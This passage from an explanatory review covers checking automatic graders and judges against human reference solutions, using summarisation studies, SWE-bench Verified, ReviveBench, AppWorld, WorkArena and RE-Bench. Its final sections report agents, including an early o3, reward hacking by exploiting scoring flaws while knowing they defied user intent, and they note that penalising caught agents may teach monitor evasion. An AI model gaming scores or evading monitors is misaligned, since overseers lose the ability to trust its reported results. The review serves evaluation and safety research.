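| Judges' view | Model better in 63.5–84.6% with no rubric | Human better in 70–95% of comparisons | Models better on all 11 qualities |

Reddit stories are an easier standard to beat than professional summaries, which probably explains much of the difference between those two studies. The conflict over paper sections is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference rewards fluent prose and hides missing content, but this cannot be the full explanation because their own win rates also come from overall rankings. Their judges scored informativeness and faithfulness before ranking the summaries, which may have drawn attention to content.

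Self-preference seems to matter less. When the researchers included each model's ratings of its own summaries, human-written summaries still led in informativeness and faithfulness for all five models, though by less.

The kind of mistake may matter more. A judge can catch a false claim in a summary by checking the source. A model that fills a conclusion with details from the rest of the paper may make no false claims. Its fault is poor selection, which the unrepaired rubrics rewarded. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so the studies can't show how much each contributes.

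### Poor references and paid writers

Poor human references have misled researchers before. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) examined the reference summaries in CNN/DM and XSUM, two datasets widely used to score summaries. The study used freelance writers to produce better ones, and crowd workers rated both sets.

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0–1) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
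|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |

A judge that ranked a good model summary above one of the original references would often have been right. A team that assumed the references were better would have mistakenly tried to fix a sound judge.

Replacing the references with paid writers' work did not solve the problem for long. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a finding that people preferred language models' summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time, so it used model-written summaries as its references. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu, Gao and Wan concluded in 2023 that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

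The later human wins do not necessarily contradict this. Liu and colleagues used much longer and more specialised sources than news stories, and the human lead grew with source length. Among the scientific papers, humans led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest.

Lambert writes that strong models now produce better training answers to users' questions than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. An answer from an ordinary paid writer is therefore no longer a reliable reference, although an expert's may be.

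### Whose preference counts

Whether a human text is better also depends on who reads it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred excerpts by writers trained in creative writing to AI excerpts in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay readers preferred them in 44.0%. An automatic judge could therefore be wrong by the experts' standard but right by the lay readers'. Choosing readers is partly choosing a standard, and Liu and colleagues chose an expert one by admitting only the 167 of 787 candidates whose ratings agreed with experts'.

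Experts can also stop preferring the human text. After the researchers trained the AI on high-quality books, experts preferred the human excerpts in about 38% of comparisons and lay readers in about 31%. An automatic judge that still ranked the human excerpts higher would have disagreed with both groups.

Readers' preferences are mixed for academic prose, which Li and colleagues used. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. But they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, and they disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy.

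Even experts in the right field often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with advanced degrees compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two people judging the same pair agreed on the better report only 58% of the time. Suppose one report really is better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.58 when p is 0.7. One expert's choice would be wrong in 30% of cases, and the majority choice of five experts in about 16%. A team should therefore collect several opinions on each pair before it concludes that the automatic judge has made a mistake.

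Ng's test works with any output better than the system's, so a human text edited by a language model can serve as the reference if readers prefer it. In *LLM or Human?*, readers chose abstracts of this kind 45% of the time, against 27–28% each for purely human and purely AI-written ones.

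## Reference solutions as a check on graders of code and agent tasks

A program usually either works or fails, so developers who train models to write code rarely need people to compare two attempts. They use a grader, an automatic check of whether a task was done. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Developers use the grades to rank models and as training rewards, so a faulty grader can do the same damage as a faulty reward function. They routinely look for faults by running a reference solution, one known to work, through the grader.

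### What a reference solution can reveal

If the grader rejects the reference solution, then the grader, the task description or the test environment is broken. A working solution should pass regardless of what the system produces, so nobody has to compare the two. The second version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, relies on similar reasoning when it excuses a planner from a rule that the human driver broke. If the grader accepts the reference, we learn only that it accepts this one solution. It may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

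| Grader | Reference solution | Other correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wants an exact copy of the reference | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Passes everything | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fails everything | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Running the reference solution catches a grader that fails everything, but not one that accepts only an exact copy of the reference or one that passes everything. The exact-copy grader makes false rejections (it fails correct work), and the grader that passes everything makes false acceptances (it passes wrong work). Running the reference can prove that a grader makes false rejections, but not that it makes none. It can never reveal a false acceptance, because the reference is a correct solution.

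Benchmark builders often also run the grader on a task that nobody has attempted, which it should mark as failed. This catches a grader that passes everything, but not one that passes every program that runs without crashing.

The optimization verification test has the same weakness. When the reference passes and the system fails, the reference has the higher score, which under this test means the optimiser is at fault. But if the grader rejected a correct program from the system, the human's solution was not better. More training would then teach the system to reproduce whatever irrelevant detail the grader requires.

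Even so, the check catches many faults with little effort. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders used in training. In one study, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) cites a published finding that a standard grading program for mathematics accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers.

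### Correct fixes that failed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python software. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, along with tests that check that nothing else broke. The tests come from the same submission as the human's fix, so that fix passes them unless the computer set-up causes trouble. Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

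OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. Many faults survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

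In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed before the tests ran. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not specify. One human fix had solved three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the description given to the models mentioned only one.

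The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and running the human fixes through the tests could not have exposed them. The audit found them by examining problems that a strong model kept failing. This is a sensible way to look for false rejections, but it misses false acceptances, which look like successes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker searched repeatedly for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the problems it sampled from the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

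Publishing the reference solutions also let them enter models' training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Such tests favour a model that has seen the reference over one that has solved the problem without seeing it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it found fewer and milder cases of memorised material.

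A fix can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt similar tasks without seeing the human authors' tests. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR then judged whether the project could accept the code, and concluded that scoring by tests overestimates what agents can do.

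### Errors that the reference and the grader share

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the faults they found while building the ReviveBench benchmark. In ten of its tasks, an agent must revive scientific software that no longer runs. In the other 13, it must rebuild the core of an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a written specification. Hidden graders compare the results with the original software, an established engineering tool or a reference program that the researchers wrote.

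The researchers logged 28 faults in their graders, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one case. The true share of false acceptances may be higher, because people are more likely to recheck the grader when a strong model fails than when it passes.

Running the reference program through the grader missed some of these faults because the program and the grader shared the same assumptions. For example, a specification might require a certain numerical method, while the grader allows an error of 0.1% from the reference. The reference program matches its own answers exactly, so it passes. But if the required method is accurate only to 0.5%, an agent that follows the specification will fail. Liu and colleagues therefore solved every case by the prescribed method and recorded the error. They found four tolerances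 that the prescribed methods could not meet, and deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

They also warn that a reference program will match expected answers it produced itself, even if it is wrong. One of their reference programs, which worked in repeated cycles, recorded an event one cycle too late, contradicting an example in the task's own specification. Nobody noticed until three language models separately produced byte-for-byte identical logs with the event one cycle earlier. The researchers recommend including an example worked out by hand.

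In another task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had applied a scaling factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is informative because independent mistakes rarely lead to exactly the same number. But language models may make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

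Agreement among models can also mislead when the reference and the grader measure different things. In one case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself before measuring it, and the grading program had not. Liu and colleagues advise checking that both programs calculate the same quantity before declaring the reference wrong.

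The reference check could not have caught either of the false acceptances. In the first, a rule gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. Passing 12 of 13 circuit designs was enough, so a submission could get full marks even if a mathematical check had proved one of its designs wrong. In the second, a fluid-simulation task, the grader relied on the submitted program's own report of its error. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could get full marks by using formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the task proved this. A reference program that ran a real simulation would also report a small error, so it would have passed without revealing that the grader never checked the reported figure.

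### Altering a correct answer in known ways

Deliberately changing a correct solution makes it more useful for checking a grader. The grader should still accept the solution if the change keeps it correct, and reject it if the change makes it wrong. This gives the verification test a pair of outputs whose true order is known in advance, without anyone having to judge them.

Xin applied the idea to four graders that compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. Xin altered 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in 43 ways, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Some alterations changed only the form of an answer, such as adding a full stop, while others changed its value, such as adding one to a number. The table shows the results for the kinds of rewriting that each grader is said to handle.

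| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted when off by one |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up and comparison | 95.2% | None |
| Exact, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | All, where the correct answer is 10,000 or more |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% | None |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | None |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers. With the default settings, 93% of the false rejections came from spaces and punctuation. A correct answer can therefore be marked wrong because of a full stop, and a model's measured accuracy depends on settings that researchers rarely report. The grader in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer that it processed, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers.

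The grader accepts some wrong answers because it allows an error of one part in 10,000. If the correct answer is 9,000, it rejects 9,001, but if the correct answer is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, which is just within the limit. For an answer of a million, it would accept anything within 100. Running the answer key through the grader cannot reveal this problem, because those answers match exactly.

Xin did not measure how often models write answers in these forms, so the percentages don't show how often models lose marks this way. But Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 real answers that a grader had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

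### Agents that do the task and something else

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) altered the reference solutions of two benchmarks for agents that use software. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps, for example to send payments. In WorkArena, they fill in forms on a business website. Each altered solution left out part of the work, entered a wrong value, or did the task correctly but also made a change that nobody had requested. A separate check of the saved data then confirmed what each altered run had done.

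AppWorld's grader rejected all 168 runs in which work was left out or done wrong. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and in the other nine the omitted field already contained the right value by default, so the result was still correct. Both graders also rejected every run that correctly solved a slightly different task, such as paying another person.

Graders often missed unrequested changes. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich's altered run sent one of them twice, and the grader still passed it. The grader looks up each new request by its recipient, so the duplicate and the original share one entry, and it never counts the requests. Duplicates passed in all three versions of this task and all three versions of a task about a music queue.

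In 33 other runs, repeating the last action changed nothing that the app counted, so those passes do not show a fault in the grader. Adding one line that counted the new records fixed both kinds of task. With that line, the grader rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

WorkArena's grader is designed to detect extra changes. A script in the web page sets a warning flag when the agent changes a field that the task didn't mention. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually lost before the grader checks for it. Abrich scheduled 84 comparisons of a correct form with one that had an extra field filled in. Only 36 gave valid results, mostly because of technical problems, and the grader passed the altered form in all 36.

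Checking after each field let the grader catch extra fields that the agent filled first and extra drop-down menus that it filled last. It still passed all eight runs in which the last entry before submission was an unrequested text field or link to another record, probably because the page registers such an entry only when the user leaves the field. A repaired version of the grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered forms and accepted all 12 correct ones.

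Abrich chose the alterations after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often they affect the grading of real agent runs. AppWorld's original agents did make duplicate requests on their own. In 29 of the 249 runs where they requested a payment, they made the same request call twice, though all 29 runs failed the task anyway.

Three published training methods use an AppWorld set that contains the dinner task and calculate rewards from the grader's verdicts alone, so sending a duplicate request earns the same reward as the correct solution. Training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. By Ng's rule for ties, this tie is a scoring error, and a human reference solution would expose it if somebody compared the saved data as well as the scores.

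### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Gupta and Joshi find that graders that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while software tests mostly err by accepting incorrect work. Tests try only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program passes if it gives the right output on those. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how much this harms training.

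Zhang trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise. The training was otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang then scored both versions on new exercises with the larger sets of tests.

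The version trained on the larger sets did only 0.20 percentage points better. Allowing for chance, its true lead was probably at most 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest difference to ignore. The weak tests did distort the measurement of progress, because they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain on new exercises.

Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which the weak tests had rewarded a program that the larger set rejected, and found that the program was definitely wrong in 47.57% of them. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.37% and 62.78%. Many of the remaining disagreements reflect faults in the tests themselves, so a stricter grader can also reject correct programs more often.

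The wrong programs seem to have come from the untrained model, which already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training. Zhang could therefore predict which exercises would reward wrong programs by sampling 16 solutions to each from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the results. *CriticHack* used the robot's early failures in much the same way.

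This fairly reassuring result holds only for small models and short training. Gupta and Joshi describe a different experiment, in which a grader for arithmetic problems also accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

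### Tasks with no best answer

Many research tasks have no correct answer, only better and worse ones. In RE-Bench, a set of tasks by METR, people and agents try to improve a piece of machine-learning research code as much as they can in a limited time. To make the scores comparable, METR gives a score of 0 to the working but mediocre starting solution that comes with each task, and a score of 1 to an expert's reference solution, which took much longer than eight hours to write (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025).

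Suppose the starting code trains a model to 60% accuracy and the expert's code reaches 80%. On a linear scale where the starting code scores 0 and the expert's code scores 1, 70% accuracy scores 0.5, 50% scores −0.5, and 84% scores 1.2. The usual Atari scale works the same way, with random play at 0 and the games tester at 1.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional machine learning experience, who could use AI assistance. Their average score was 0.64. The expert behind the reference had far more time, so this score does not mean that they were worse than the expert. For an agent given eight hours, the fairer reference is what people achieved in eight hours, because the test requires a performance that the system could have produced. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3, the model METR was evaluating, performed like a person at the 24th percentile. It did worse than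 o1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with 16 hours it roughly matched what o1 could do in one hour. These results are from early 2025, and newer agents are much stronger.

METR counted time slightly differently for agents and people. For DeepSeek-V3, it kept the best of many separate 30-minute attempts, so eight hours meant 16 attempts. To estimate what a person could do in 16 hours, it took the better of two experts' eight-hour results. Keeping the best attempt rewards luck, and METR left out one of the seven RE-Bench tasks because models often did well on it by guessing lucky numbers.

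A score above 1 means that the result beat the expert's solution on the measured quantity. The agent may have found a better solution, in which case the reference can no longer show what the agent's work is missing, as happened when the Stanford helicopter outflew its pilot. But a high score may also come from luck, or from an exploit such as the boat's circling in CoastRunners. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read what the agent did.

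### High scores without the work

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) later reported that some agents got high scores without doing the task, by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring or the task's set-up. METR found that an early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it happened in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because agents can see the whole scoring function, but the tasks are also harder and the agents' software differed.

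METR had tried the tasks on both people and agents beforehand, partly to make them hard to cheat on. The human attempts gave little warning of what the agents would do. People could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who raised their score the way the agents did. A few others bent the rules in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late. A human reference shows that the task can be done honestly and what score honest work earns. It doesn't show what score someone can get without doing the work, because people who understand the task rarely try.

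The reference still helps identify suspicious scores. On RE-Bench, METR read the runs with unusually high scores. In the three groups of tasks where it found cheating, it then read every run and found many more attempts to cheat, most of which had not raised the score. This method does not work on tasks with a simple pass mark, where an honest success and a dishonest one both score 1. For those tasks, METR had another language model read the runs and flag suspicious ones for people to check.

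Neither method finds every case. In one set of runs by an older model, two cases were found by both methods, two only by the language model, and one only by the search for high scores. METR therefore thinks its counts may be far too low.

An agent's written reasoning can add evidence of cheating. METR built a classifier to look for signs of cheating in o3's reasoning, and people who read the flagged examples agreed with it. In a later progress report, METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the hint.

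When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" all ten times. On a different task, adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR suggests fixing weaknesses in the scoring function when they are found, as Ng also advises for scoring errors. It warns against simply penalising the agents that a monitor catches, since this may teach them to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. If obvious cases stopped appearing after such training, developers would have to search more carefully.
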